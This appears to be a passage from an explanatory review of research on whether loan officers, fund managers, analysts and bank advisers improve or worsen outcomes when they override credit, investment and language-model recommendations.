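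Next, he trained a separate model for each officer, this time to imitate her decisions. He used the part of the loan size that this model could predict from the recorded facts as his measure of hard information, and the remainder as his measure of soft information. If the model predicts a loan of 50,000 yuan and the officer approves 60,000, the extra 10,000 presumably reflects something in the photographs or the phone call. It might also reflect her mood, so Liu checked whether the remainder predicts how loans turn out. He found that moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the remainder is associated with a 1.5% higher profit rate, and that officers whose decisions contain more of it have lower default rates.

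So these officers did learn something from their calls, but they lost more by using the information in the file poorly. In the repayment model, 147 variables had strong predictive power (counting each category of a fact separately), while individual officers used between 25 and 56. They also mostly considered each fact separately, so they missed cases where one fact changes how much another matters, as when education matters more in some industries than in others.

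Loan officers also overreacted to alarming accounting figures, cutting loans by more than the figures justified. Such figures were a real warning, since 28.1% of borrowers who later defaulted had at least one among the worst 5% for all borrowers, compared with 15.8% of those who didn't default. Officers also responded by gathering more soft information, which is sensible because asking about a sudden drop in cash flow is likely to be more informative than asking about an ordinary month.

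Liu's result points to a division of labour in which officers make the calls and a model weighs the information, though he didn't test this arrangement. He calculated the 38% for borrowers whom officers had already approved, and his measure of soft information will include some recorded facts if the imitation of an officer is imperfect. An officer's hunch could therefore add to her own reading of the file but add less to the model's.

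### A slider for trade creditors

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, came closer to testing overrides. They studied 428 companies that offer trade credit, which means they sell goods to other businesses and let them pay later. The companies subscribed to Credit2B, a service that used a neural network to score customers and recommend a credit line for each. This trade credit carries no interest, so the lender's main decision is how much to allow.

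On 30 November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the companies began seeing a slider next to each customer's score. It was set to the recommended credit line, and they could move it towards "conservative" or "aggressive". The instructions were to move it if they had proprietary information about the customer. The other half saw no change, and neither group knew it was part of an experiment.

The slider mattered because many of these companies needed a Credit2B report to approve a sale on credit, and their own controls limited how far staff could depart from it. Moving the slider changed the report, so a credit manager could depart from the model and still have the required report on file. Credit2B didn't save the slider's positions, so the researchers inferred its use from the gap between what a customer owed and what the model had recommended. This gap grew 18% more among companies with the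 slider than among those without it.

The companies with the slider made many small cuts to customers' credit and a few large increases, without lending more overall. To test whether the credit managers could tell which customers' payments were about to improve, the researchers fixed each company's portfolio as it stood in December and followed the customers through January and February. On average, the managers had directed credit to customers whose payments then improved. The share of current balances that became overdue fell by 13% more in the slider group, and the customers' scores from Experian, a credit bureau, rose by 2 to 3 points more on a scale of 100.

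Almost all of this gain came from private companies without a Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn account. The slider made no measurable difference for listed companies or for private ones with an account. Costello and colleagues take this to mean that the model already included much of the information that used to give suppliers an advantage. A supplier still knew more than the model about customers with little public information. Its notes might record that a customer had promised to pay eventually because the supplier had been generous with its terms from the start.

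Where many suppliers competed for the same customer, those with the slider ended up with worse payers. More balances became overdue or went to collection, and the Experian score fell by 1.2 points more than in the control group. Orders also rose by 68% more at the companies with the slider, so they may have deliberately accepted slow payers to win business. A model trained only to predict late payment can't take the value of those extra orders into account. However, the order data are totals for each supplier, so they don't show whether the extra orders came from the customers that suppliers were competing for.

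This experiment is good evidence about discretion because the researchers assigned it at random, but it didn't compare people with a model used without human judgment. The average gap between recommended and actual credit was already 62% across the data, so the control group was using plenty of judgment too. The experiment measured the effect of somewhat more discretion over two months, and most of the damage from a bad decision would show up later. The researchers had reasons from earlier theory for the subgroups they chose, but they didn't register them in advance. Costello also sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

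### A lender that brought its officers back

At a small-business lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang, loan officers made every decision from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system decided alone from 2021. In mid-2023 the company brought in experienced officers from other institutions and gave them the final say over the AI's recommendations. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, give two reasons for this last change. Regulators had capped the company's interest rates at 24%, so the AI could no longer offset high risk by charging high rates. Tougher competition had also pushed the company towards borrowers for whom soft information was likely to matter more.

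The AI uses over 20,000 variables to recommend approval or rejection. Even when it recommends rejection, it proposes an amount, an interest rate and a term. The company then randomly assigns the application to an officer, who meets online for about half an hour with the borrower and the employee who took the application. The officer decides and writes down why.

The officers used their discretion to lend more generously than the AI recommended. Chen and colleagues studied 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024, 61% of which the AI had recommended rejecting. On average, the officers granted credit lines of about 162,000 yuan at 14.5% interest, while the AI had proposed 127,000 yuan at 18.2%. They also gave borrowers about eight months longer to repay.

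To value these changes, the researchers compared the profit on each loan with an estimate of what it would have earned on the AI's terms. In an example from their appendix, the AI recommends a credit line of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer grants 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower draws 100,000, and the company makes 5,933 yuan after discounting. Since the AI's credit line was half as large, the researchers assume that the borrower would have drawn half as much and repaid on the same pattern. At the AI's rate, the company would then have made 3,491 yuan. The officer's contribution is the difference, 2,442 yuan, or 2.44% of the amount borrowed.

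The officers' decisions earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, 8.6% more than the 12,109 yuan the AI's would have earned. But the officers' changes lowered profit on about 43% of the loans.

It is hard to say how much of the officers' higher profits comes from good judgment. In the appendix example, the AI's terms earn 7.0% on the money lent and the officer's earn 5.9%. The officer earns more in total only because she lends twice as much and the AI's other 50,000 yuan is counted as idle. A lender with spare money does gain from the larger loan, but one that could lend the 50,000 yuan to someone else on similar terms would earn more by following the AI. The same doubt applies to the averages, since the officers' credit lines were 27% larger but their profits were only 8.6% higher.

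For loans that the AI had rejected, the researchers also assume that the company would have lent other borrowers the amount the AI had proposed, at the previous month's average rate, and that they would have repaid as the actual borrower did. But the AI rejected the actual borrowers because it rated them as too risky, so the money might have gone to safer ones. If so, the estimate understates the AI's performance.

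The sample also contains only approved loans. The company told the researchers that privacy law prevents it from keeping data on rejected applicants, and that officers rarely reject anyone whom the AI would approve. If that is right, most of the missing applicants are ones whom both the officer and the AI would have rejected. Even so, the study can assess only low-side overrides and changed terms, not whether the officers' few high-side overrides were good decisions. The researchers also had to drop 6,791 of the year's 28,198 approved loans because the borrowers had not finished repaying, and a generous officer's mistakes may be among those loans.

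### Family support, hometowns and holidays

Chen and colleagues focus less on the average than on what makes the officers' contribution larger or smaller. They had research assistants classify 2,000 of the officers' notes by topic, then used these to train a language model to classify the rest. They compared loans with and without each feature, controlling for the month, the borrower's industry and the officer. The table shows how much higher or lower the officers' contribution was on loans with each feature than on loans without it, in yuan per 100,000 yuan borrowed. Brackets mark estimates that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

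| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | All of 2024 | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long note by the officer | 25% | 366 | (263) | 479 |
| Note on business prospects | 14% | 215 | (22) | 466 |
| Note on support from family | 13% | 460 | (204) | 787 |
| Note explaining a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15% | 440 | 404 | 483 |
| Referral by a client or acquaintance | 34% | 219 | 267 | (154) |
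| Officer and borrower from the same province | 5% | −998 | −1,569 | (−306) |
| Application from a remote area | 13% | −596 | −884 | (−203) |
| Officer behind colleagues in approvals | 41% | −700 | −597 | −937 |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | 38% | −1,465 | −1,324 | −1,718 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had processed | 18% | −481 | −353 | −737 |
| Approved in a peak hour | 26% | −233 | (−1) | −603 |
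| Approved just before or after a holiday | 5% | −385 | (−221) | −846 |

The first five rows are the study's measures of soft information, and all are associated with a larger contribution over the year. For example, an officer might note that a borrower's two daughters have little debt and would support the business. No credit bureau records that, and the officer still has to judge whether the daughters mean it. Some of the effect may again come from loan size, because a reassuring note also gives the officer a reason to lend more. When the researchers instead assumed that borrowers would have drawn the same amount from the AI's credit line wherever it was large enough, the only measures still associated with a larger contribution were the notes explaining a lawsuit or odd cash flow and, more weakly, the referrals.

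The next three rows concern incentives. Officers contributed 998 yuan less when they came from the same province as the borrower, which the researchers attributed to favouritism. If the shared origin had mainly given officers better information, they should have contributed more. Officers also did worse in remote areas, where it was harder to visit and supervise the employees who collect the applications, some of whom may have wanted to help a weak borrower. A large screen in the meeting room showed each officer's progress towards approval targets in real time, and officers who were behind for the day made worse changes. All three effects remained when the researchers held the drawn amount fixed, so they are better supported than most of the gains from soft information.

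Chen and colleagues attribute the effects in the next two rows to algorithm aversion. One officer told them that "with more than ten years of experience, we have better judgement than the model." That remark clearly expresses aversion, but the two rows measure it only indirectly. Borrowers who owe money to several lenders are complicated cases, and officers might do badly with them because the calculations are hard, as the car lender's underwriters did, without distrusting the AI. An officer who asks to see a bank statement may simply be careful. The last two rows are proxies for mental fatigue, and their effects are smaller.

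All twelve features together explain only about 3% of the variation in the officers' contribution, so a manager who knew all of them would still have little idea whether a particular override would help.

Until 1 July 2024, the company did not explicitly consider loan quality when it evaluated officers. Under the new policy, half of the evaluation depends on the number of loans they approve and half on the default rate of the loans they approved in the previous 12 months. As the last two columns of the table show, the loss linked to a shared home province then fell from 1,569 yuan to 306, and notes about family support became far more valuable. But the losses linked to borrowers with other loans, to peak hours and to lagging behind colleagues all grew. Chen and colleagues suggest that officers who were accountable for the quality of their loans relied less on the AI, including where it was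 better than they were.

The policy may not be the cause. It applied to every officer at once, so there is no comparison group. At about the same time, the company separated the lending department from the one that finds borrowers. The officers also had six more months of practice. Loans from the second half of the year had less time to finish, so excluding unfinished loans removes more of them and leaves a larger share of those that borrowers repaid quickly.

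### Reviewers who make credit dearer

The Chinese officers were more generous than their model, but reviewers at LendingClub, an American online lender, were less generous than theirs. LendingClub's algorithm sets an interest rate, and for some borrowers a person then verifies the application and can revise the result. *Second Opinions* (2026) compares borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles and finds that those who went through human verification paid significantly higher rates. The reviewers' changes also helped predict default, even after accounting for the algorithm's prediction.

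The argument depends on the claim that LendingClub picks borrowers for verification at random. If it picks applications that look suspicious, verified borrowers would be riskier from the start. They would pay more and default more often even if the reviewers had no skill, which is the pattern the study reports. Comparing borrowers with identical profiles accounts only for the facts in the researchers' data, and LendingClub could have used something else to choose, such as how an applicant filled in the form. If the selection were random, verified and unverified borrowers should have similar loan sizes, incomes and credit histories before any matching, and matching should hardly change the result. The causal claim is provisional until someone shows this.

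If the selection was random, the verified borrowers were no riskier on average than the others, so their higher average rate can't be a response to higher risk. It would have to come from caution, or from the algorithm pricing everyone too low. Reviewers could still have shown skill by raising rates most for the verified borrowers who later defaulted. But a higher rate also makes a loan harder to repay, so the increases could have caused some of those defaults. *Second Opinions* concludes that screening better explains the link between higher rates and default. It also describes the reviewers as processing the same information differently, perhaps erring on the side of caution because of their incentives or uncertainty about the AI.

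Harding and Vasconcelos (2022), in *Managers versus Machines*, studied a large American bank whose managers may adjust the scorecard's rating of a business loan. The managers mostly raised the risk grade. Machine-learning models could reproduce their behaviour from the borrower's accounts and the soft information available in the loan review. This suggests that much of what the managers call intuition depends on facts that the bank could add to the scorecard. It doesn't show that the bank should add them, because a model can also learn to reproduce bad judgment.

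This caution is understandable. A reviewer's employer will see if a borrower she passes defaults, but won't see her mistake if she prices a good borrower out of the loan, because a loan that was never made has no repayment record (the selective labels problem).

### Why the results differ

The studies conflict less than they seem to, because borrowers can be difficult to assess in two different ways. Some are complicated, with, for example, six debts, an irregular income and a bankruptcy, all of it on file. Others are obscure, with very little on file. Models do better with complicated borrowers because they can use more facts and the connections between them, as Liu found. People can do better with obscure borrowers, but only if their job gives them facts that the model lacks. Costello's credit managers dealt with their customers all the time, and they did better than the control group only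 where there was little public information about the customer. The car lender's underwriters worked mostly from the file. Jansen and colleagues measured how hard a loan is to predict, which mixes both kinds of difficulty, and a person with no extra information will struggle with either.

Incentives also affect how officers use what they know. The car underwriters wanted to win auctions and the Chinese officers wanted to keep up with the screen in the meeting room, and both conceded too much. Liu's officers earned bonuses tied to the revenue from their loans, couldn't solicit borrowers and had no role in collecting debts. They still lent far too much to bad borrowers and far too little to good ones, so better incentives alone won't correct poor calculations. In the slider experiment, lending to slow payers may have been in the company's interest, but a bank that judged its officers by default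 rates alone would have considered it a failure.

The algorithm's 10.2% gain in car lending is not comparable to the officers' 8.6% gain in Zhejiang, because the people in the studies had different tasks and were compared with different alternatives.

| Study | What the person could do | Compared with | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jansen and colleagues | Decide alone | An algorithm deciding alone, assigned at random | Profit per loan and defaults |
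| Liu | Decide alone | A model's allocation of the same loans, calculated afterwards | Estimated profit |
| Costello and colleagues | Change a recommended credit line more easily | Lenders with less room to change it, assigned at random | Late payment over two months |
| Chen and colleagues | Accept or change every recommendation | The AI's terms, with results estimated | Profit per approved loan |
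| *Second Opinions* | Verify a borrower and revise the price | Unverified borrowers with the same recorded profile | Interest rates and defaults |

None of them randomly assigned applications either to a model alone or to the same model with an officer who makes the final decision. The Chinese company nearly made this comparison when it brought its officers back, but the cap on interest rates and the mix of borrowers changed at the same time. It could still do so by following the AI's decisions, including rejections, for a random tenth of applications and comparing total profit. This would take little extra work because the company already assigns applications to officers at random.

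Even that experiment might miss one reason for keeping officers. Lenders differ widely in how far they automate, and Khoei (2026), in *When Models Fail*, proposes that some keep people as a safeguard against model risk, the errors that follow when conditions change in ways the training data didn't include. An officer who costs a lender a little profit in ordinary years could be worth having in a crisis. But the lender would need some reason to think that she would notice the change before it appeared in the default figures, and that her response would be better than tightening the threshold for everyone. Data from two months of trade credit and one year of loans in Zhejiang can't show whether she would do either.

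## Do fund managers gain by overriding quantitative signals?

There is very little evidence on whether fund managers gain by changing the portfolio that a model recommends, because funds rarely publish those recommendations and outsiders can't see the overrides. With that data, fund managers should be easier to study than loan officers, because a stock's price is public even if the manager refused to buy it. Researchers have mostly compared whole funds with each other, or analysts' forecasts with a model's. Their results suggest that people can improve a model's forecasts when they have information that the model doesn't use, especially over short horizons.

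### Building, adjusting and suspending a model

Suppose a fund's model ranks 500 stocks each month and buys the top 50. People build the model, choosing, for example, to rank companies by cash flow instead of reported profit. They may also adjust its portfolio. A manager might drop one of the 50 stocks because the company has just announced a fire at its main factory. Or they may suspend the model and stop all trading.

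Even a fund that never overrides its model depends on the judgment of the model's builders. They can test a change to the model on past data before using it, and the change then applies to every stock the model covers. A manager's adjustment affects only one position and often responds to news that past data can't help evaluate. Managers suspend a model so rarely that a fund may never have enough cases to judge whether doing so helps.

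Fabozzi, Focardi and Jonas surveyed 31 American and European asset managers in 2007 for *Challenges in Quantitative Equity Management* (2008). Two thirds had model-driven processes that left people only 5–10% discretion. Most of this discretion was *oversight*, in which staff check that the numbers make sense and hold back orders for companies in the news. In a *fundamental overlay*, the manager's own opinion of a company also changes how much of it the fund holds. Of the respondents, 68% disagreed that the most effective process combines quantitative tools with such an overlay, and 26% agreed.

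Opponents said that an overlay lets emotion back in, and that a firm should improve its model if it finds a weakness. Supporters replied that some information, such as the effects of exchange rates, is hard to put into a model. A manager whose quantitative funds didn't allow these overrides still wanted to hear from analysts before a big trade. If the model gave a buy signal for a German bank, he said, an analyst might know that German banks had invested heavily in American subprime mortgages. In 2007 that was a "broken leg" in Meehl's sense, but because it affected many banks, the fund could also have added it to the model.

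The survey collected opinions, not results. Many respondents ran quantitative departments and had reason to believe in their models, though most of the consultants and fund-rating firms that Fabozzi and colleagues interviewed agreed with them. The survey is also nearly twenty years old, from a time when most financial models were simple regressions.

### Giving a view the weight it deserves

A manager who disagrees with a forecast can combine it with her own view instead of simply accepting or rejecting it. Around 1990, Fischer Black and Robert Litterman of Goldman Sachs devised a method that weights her view and a prior forecast by their precision (one divided by the variance). Their prior is the set of expected returns that would lead an investor with no views of her own to hold every asset in proportion to its market value. A quantitative fund can use its model's forecasts as the prior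 instead.

For a single asset, let m be the prior forecast and s its standard deviation, and let v be the manager's view and t its standard deviation. The combined forecast is

(m/s² + v/t²) / (1/s² + 1/t²).

Suppose the model's forecast of a stock's return next year is 4%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the manager's is 10%, with a standard deviation of 4. These standard deviations describe uncertainty about the expected return, and the actual return will vary much more. The precisions (one over the variance) are 1/4 and 1/16, so the model's forecast gets four times as much weight as the manager's, and the combined forecast is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 10% = 5.2%. Its standard deviation is about 1.8 points, slightly less than the model's.

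With several assets, the method also uses a view about one asset to adjust the forecasts for the others. Suppose the model's forecast for a second stock is also 4%, with the same uncertainty, and its errors for the two stocks have a correlation of 0.5. The manager's view of the first stock then raises the forecast for the second to 4.6%. If she raised only the first forecast by hand, the second would stay at 4%.

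The method relies on the manager to state her uncertainty honestly. The table shows what happens if her view has a standard deviation of 4 points but she claims a smaller one.

| Standard deviation she claims | Weight on her view | Combined forecast | True standard deviation of the combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 5.2% | 1.8 |
| 3 | 31% | 5.8% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 50% | 7.0% | 2.2 |
| 1 | 80% | 8.8% | 3.2 |

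The model's standard deviation is 2, so the fund would do better to ignore her if she claims one below about 2.4. Her mistake also makes the fund buy too much. If it sizes its holdings in proportion to the expected return, her honest view raises the holding by 30%, while a claimed standard deviation of 2 raises it by 75%.

The formula also assumes that her errors are unrelated to the model's. If their correlation were 0.5, as in the earlier loan-loss example, her view would deserve no weight here, even if she were honest about its precision.

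A fund can detect some overconfidence without waiting for returns. If the manager's and the model's forecast errors were independent and each had a standard deviation of 2 points, the two forecasts would be within 2.8 points of each other about two thirds of the time. If they are usually 6 points apart, at least one of them must be less accurate than assumed. The fund needs actual returns to find out which, and those are very noisy. As Fabozzi and colleagues point out, Bayesian statistics provides rules for combining a judgment with data, but not for turning an intuition about a unique event into a probability.

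### Funds run by people and funds run by rules

*Man vs. Machine* (Harvey, Rattray and colleagues, 2017) compared discretionary hedge funds, where people make the daily investment decisions, with systematic ones, where a computer follows rules with little or no daily intervention. The study used a database of more than 9,000 funds and covered 1996 to 2014. Some of the funds pick stocks, while the others, known as macro funds, bet on things like currencies, interest rates and whole markets.

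Their main measure is alpha, a fund's return minus what it would have earned from its exposure to well-known sources of return, such as the stock market or cheap stocks. The appraisal ratio divides alpha by the volatility of the return that those sources don't explain. All figures in the table are annual averages after fees.

| Type of fund | Return above cash | Alpha | Unexplained volatility | Appraisal ratio |
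|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic macro | 5.0% | 4.9% | 10.9% | 0.44 |
| Discretionary macro | 2.9% | 1.6% | 5.1% | 0.31 |
| Systematic equity | 2.9% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 0.35 |
| Discretionary equity | 4.1% | 1.2% | 4.8% | 0.25 |

Systematic macro funds had an alpha 3.3 points higher than discretionary ones, but the t-statistic of that difference was only 1.66. The difference was close to zero among equity funds. Within each type, the fund at the 75th percentile had an alpha 5.9 to 10.5 points higher than the fund at the 25th, so an investor's choice of fund mattered more than whether people or rules ran it.

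The comparison itself has some weaknesses. Harvey and colleagues classified a fund as systematic if its description contained any of six text strings, including "model" and "system". A stock picker's fund would count as systematic if its description said he looks for companies with a sound business model. All four researchers had also worked for or advised Man Group, which sells systematic funds.

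More importantly, the study doesn't measure overrides, and it wasn't meant to. A discretionary manager may start with a model's ranking, and staff at a systematic fund may cancel trades its model recommends. The word "quantitative" appeared only 1.7 times as often in descriptions of systematic macro funds as in those of discretionary ones. If discretionary managers improve on weak models while systematic funds follow better ones unchanged, the two groups could earn the same even though overrides helped. They could also earn the same if discretionary managers had better information but wasted some of it. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to compare each fund's model portfolio with the one it actually held, probably over many years.

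### Where analysts know more than the model

Some researchers study forecasts instead of funds. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, trained an "AI analyst" on company disclosures, industry trends and economic indicators. It predicted stock returns better than most human analysts. The humans did better where knowledge of an institution was crucial, as with companies in financial distress or with many intangible assets. The AI did better when there was a lot of information and it was transparent.

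This resembles the pattern in lending, where models do well with complicated borrowers and people have a chance with obscure ones. A balance sheet shows little about the value of an unfinished drug or a loyal team of engineers, and an analyst who has followed the company for years may know more. But the advantage can shift. Cao and colleagues found that analysts caught up with the machine after alternative data (information from outside the usual accounts and prices) became available, but only if their employers had built up AI capabilities.

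The researchers then gave the analysts' forecasts to the model as additional inputs. According to their summary in IR Impact, *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023), the combined model beat 57.8% of the analysts' forecasts and, in most years, the AI alone. The other 42% or so of the analysts' forecasts were at least as good, but an investor would have had to know in advance which ones to follow. The combination also substantially reduced extreme errors, which may matter more to a fund than average accuracy, since one very bad position can erase many small gains.

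This is evidence of complementarity, but the analysts supplied forecasts rather than overriding the model, which learned from past data how much weight to give them. In most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, a person made the final decision, and there was no complementarity on average. The results aren't directly comparable, because the tasks were different and professional analysts have more private information than most participants in experiments. Still, they give a fund a reason to collect its analysts' opinions as data before it lets the analysts change the portfolio.

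The value of those opinions also depends on how far ahead they look. In *Noise in Expectations*, de Silva and Thesmar (2024) found that analysts' forecasts of company earnings were more accurate than statistical forecasts in the short run but less accurate in the long run. They concluded that this happens because the advantage from analysts' extra information fades quickly as the horizon gets longer, while their bias (a tendency to be too high or too low) and noise (random scatter) grow strongly.

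This can reverse the ranking, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an analyst forecasting next quarter's earnings has extra information that reduces her average squared error by 5, while her bias adds 1 and her noise adds 2. Her error is then 2 lower than the statistical forecast's. For earnings in three years, her information might reduce the error by only 1, while bias adds 3 and noise adds 5, making her error 7 higher. Averaging several analysts' forecasts would remove much of the noise but none of the bias they share.

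A fund could therefore let its analysts adjust the model's forecast for the next quarter but give them little or no say over forecasts for later quarters. Giving the analysts' judgment the same weight at every horizon would repeat the mistake of the branch manager who gave her opinion the same weight at every cash machine. However, a better earnings forecast makes the fund money only if the share price doesn't already reflect it.

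### When the inputs change their meaning

People can also notice when a number no longer means what it used to. Suppose a company has a market value of $80 million and book equity (assets minus debts in its accounts) of $100 million. It reports a $20 million pension deficit only in a footnote. Its book-to-market ratio is 1.25, and a model that selects cheap stocks might buy it. A new accounting standard then requires the company to put the deficit on its balance sheet, which lowers book equity to $80 million and the ratio to 1.0. The model may now sell the stock, even though the business hasn't changed.

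Dyer, Guest and Yu (2021), in *The Effect of New Accounting Standards on the Performance of Quantitative Investors*, studied American mutual funds before and after three new accounting standards took effect. These covered pensions (December 2006), minority stakes in subsidiaries (December 2008) and leases (December 2018). The researchers counted quantitative phrases in the funds' official filings, then classified the tenth of funds with the most as quantitative and those with none as discretionary. They compared how each group's returns changed from the year before a new standard to the year after.

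The quantitative funds' returns fell by 0.28 percentage points a month relative to those of discretionary funds, or about 3.3% over the year. Most of the loss came in the first six months, and there was none in the second year. It was mainly among funds that favour stocks with a high ratio of book value to market value, with a relative drop of 0.44 points a month. Funds that relied on price trends or company size, which don't depend on accounting rules, showed no such loss. The quantitative funds also traded more after the accounting changes, as one would expect if their models treated a new definition as new information about a company.

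Two of the three periods were unusual for other reasons. The year after the pension standard includes August 2007, when many quantitative funds lost money at the same time. The standard on minority stakes took effect during the financial crisis and had the largest gap, 0.51 points a month in the simplest comparison, against 0.26 for pensions and 0.20 for leases. The results for price trends and size are evidence against a shock to all quantitative funds, but they don't rule out one that hit only quantitative funds buying cheap stocks.

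Dyer, Guest and Yu (2025) are more cautious in the published version, *New accounting standards and the performance of quantitative investors*. They find the effect only for a few standards that significantly change important figures, and they conclude that quantitative funds generally adapt well. They also link the funds' results to the stocks that the standards affected, which makes the accounting explanation more convincing.

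In the 2021 paper, the researchers also looked for signs that human involvement helps. When they widened the quantitative group from the top tenth of funds to the top half, adding many that probably mix models with judgment, the monthly loss fell from 0.28 to 0.12 points. Quantitative funds with high management fees, which may employ more people, also lost less. This fits the idea that people noticed the problem and corrected for it. But the researchers did not observe any actual overrides, and some of the added funds may hardly use models, in which case they had little to correct.

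If an analyst notices the problem, overriding individual stocks is a slow way to deal with it. The analyst might help most by telling the people who built the model. The footnotes had already disclosed most of the amounts that the three standards moved, so the model's builders could often recalculate past balance sheets under the new rule and refit the model. Until they do, the fund could reduce the weight of the affected ratio for every company.

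### Signals that come with an argument

A manager who wants to check a conventional model's score looks at the inputs and the model's past accuracy. A language model can produce a score along with several paragraphs explaining why the stock should rise. The manager then has to judge the argument as well as the score, and the argument may be wrong even if it reads well.

*Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, March 2026) tests whether human checking helps. The two researchers, from Spain's securities regulator, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score the 35 stocks in Spain's main index every month from April 2025 to January 2026. For each set of scores, they calculated the return on a portfolio that bought the five highest-scoring stocks and bet against the five lowest.

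The scores came from three procedures. The first used a simple prompt that did not specify a method. The second used a structured prompt that specified twelve measures, such as the price-to-earnings ratio, and a weight for each. In the third, a person checked the answers to the structured prompt and had the language model correct faulty calculations, outdated figures and misread ratios. The table shows the averages over the four systems.

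| Procedure | Monthly return above the index | Stocks for which the direction was right |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 0.35% | 55.4% |
| Structured prompt | 2.24% | 57.9% |
| Structured prompt with human review | 3.04% | 57.1% |

Most of the improvement came from the instructions, which people had written before the language model produced any score. Writing them is closer to building a model than to overriding one. Human review added another 0.8 percentage points a month on average, but the gain varied widely. ChatGPT's portfolio rose from 1.5% to 3.0% a month, while Gemini's rose only from 2.8% to 3.0%. The share of stocks whose direction the systems predicted correctly fell slightly.

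Ten months is far too short to establish that the review helped. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk report that, after review, all four portfolios beat the index by a statistically significant margin, though for DeepSeek only at the 10% level. That comparison doesn't show whether the reviewed portfolios beat the unreviewed ones. The four systems also chose from the same 35 stocks in the same months, so their results aren't independent. The researchers warn against relying on individual figures.

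The timing of the review is also a problem, because it could continue after the first trading day of the month, although the portfolios count as bought on that day. A reviewer still correcting scores on the third day may have seen how the stocks have moved, and this could influence which scores she questions, even though the scores were supposed to use only information from before the month began. An investor would also have had to wait for the corrections before buying.

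The study is more useful for showing what errors a reviewer has to look for. In one case, a system scored Amadeus IT Group using the accounts of a different company, Amadeus Fire. In another, every bank got the same score of 0.85. One system reported a weighted score of 0.71 when the correct answer was 0.56, and some treated a low price-to-earnings ratio as a bad sign, although it may mean that a stock is cheap. A system could also acknowledge an error when someone pointed it out, then keep using the wrong figure.

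Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk use the term *fluency trap* for the danger that a coherent explanation can hide a faulty number. If a language model explains a wrong score as persuasively as a right one, its explanation is no evidence that the score is right. The company's name, the date of a price and the source of a profit figure are much better evidence because someone can check them. But with twelve measures for each of 35 stocks, a reviewer would have to check 420 figures every month for each system. Software could do part of this work, such as redoing the arithmetic, while the reviewer decides whether each figure is the right one to use.

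The systems made fewer arithmetic errors and invented fewer facts as the ten months went on, although mistakes of every kind still recurred in January 2026. Newer systems may need less correction, which would reduce the benefit of having someone catch errors but not any benefit from private information. The experiment measured only the benefit of catching errors, because the reviewer's task was to correct the language model's work, not to add information of her own.

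A strategy's past record can also be misleading. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a commentary by Sury, a finance professor at the University of Texas at Austin, describes students whose language model "predicted" the chipmaker Nvidia's 2023 rise almost perfectly. Its performance collapsed when they tested it on a period just after its training data ended, apparently because that data had included Nvidia's rise. The Spanish study avoided this error by collecting the scores before the returns existed. A manager who is shown an impressive historical test should therefore ask when the language model's training data ended.

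Software is also taking over some of the model-building. *Towards Autonomous Formulaic Alpha Discovery* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems that generate formulas for ranking stocks, test them on past data, keep the best and then generate variations. A formula's measured performance is its true usefulness plus noise, so choosing the highest scores also selects for luck. If a system tries 1,000 worthless formulas, about 23 will show a t-statistic above 2 by chance. Someone approving a formula can't judge its record without knowing how many others the system tried. Sury recommends logging every test and correcting the results for the number of tests.

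### What funds say about sign-off

Large funds describe their use of language models mainly as research assistance. In October 2026, Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* relayed a Business Insider report on executives' remarks at a conference. Some investment teams at Citadel have built AI versions of themselves that do research independently. But Citadel encourages the teams that study individual companies to use AI to challenge their ideas and prepare for meetings, rather than have it develop an investment case on its own. Greg Bond, the chief investment officer of Man Group, warned of "cognitive surrender", in which employees come to depend too much on AI output.

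Sury gives more detail about who approves what but doesn't give his source. At Bridgewater, he writes, a portfolio manager must approve any trade the system suggests. Man Group's AlphaGPT drafts the reasons for trades and flags anomalies in data before they reach the signals the firm trades on. At D.E. Shaw, individual desks build their own tools, while a central team makes sure they log their prompts and follow the firm's rules on using models.

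The executives were describing their own firms in public, and clients like to hear that an experienced person is in charge. Neither account includes figures on how often managers refuse a suggested trade or what the refused trades would have earned, so we don't know whether the sign-off improves returns.

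## Who should have the last word on automated investment advice?

Two people may be able to override automated investment advice. An adviser can change the software's recommendation before the customer sees it, and the customer can then accept or reject the advice. An adviser who steps in may therefore affect the result both by making the advice better or worse and by making the customer more or less likely to follow it.

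An adviser's changes can make an automated recommendation less valuable and still increase customers' total gain, if more customers follow it as a result. Suppose a recommendation is worth €100 to each customer who follows it, and 60 of 100 do. Together they gain €6,000. If an adviser's changes reduce the value to €90 but 75 customers follow it, they gain €6,750.

### Bankers who may change the model's advice

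*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects at one of Germany's largest savings banks. In 2021 the bank was considering letting customers invest in personal loans to strangers. The researchers trained a neural network on past loans from an online lending platform. It predicted default from seven facts, such as the borrower's income, occupation and reason for borrowing, and was right in 73% of test cases.

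Twenty-seven experienced bankers then judged ten loans each, once before and once after seeing the model's risk rating. They had the final say, and they could earn €10 for a correct recommendation. But they saw only the seven facts the model had used, so they had no private information about the borrowers.

The bankers' recommendations matched the model's in about 58% of cases before they saw its rating and in 70% afterwards. Their final recommendations were about 3 percentage points less accurate than the model's, which could easily be chance. Yang and colleagues conclude that giving bankers the final say didn't make the advice worse, but with so few bankers, the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of 2.

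These figures imply that bankers were right in 45% of their overrides, just short of the 50% they needed to break even. If they departed from the model in 30% of cases and accuracy fell by 3 points, they corrected about 13.5 recommendations in every 100 and spoiled about 16.5.

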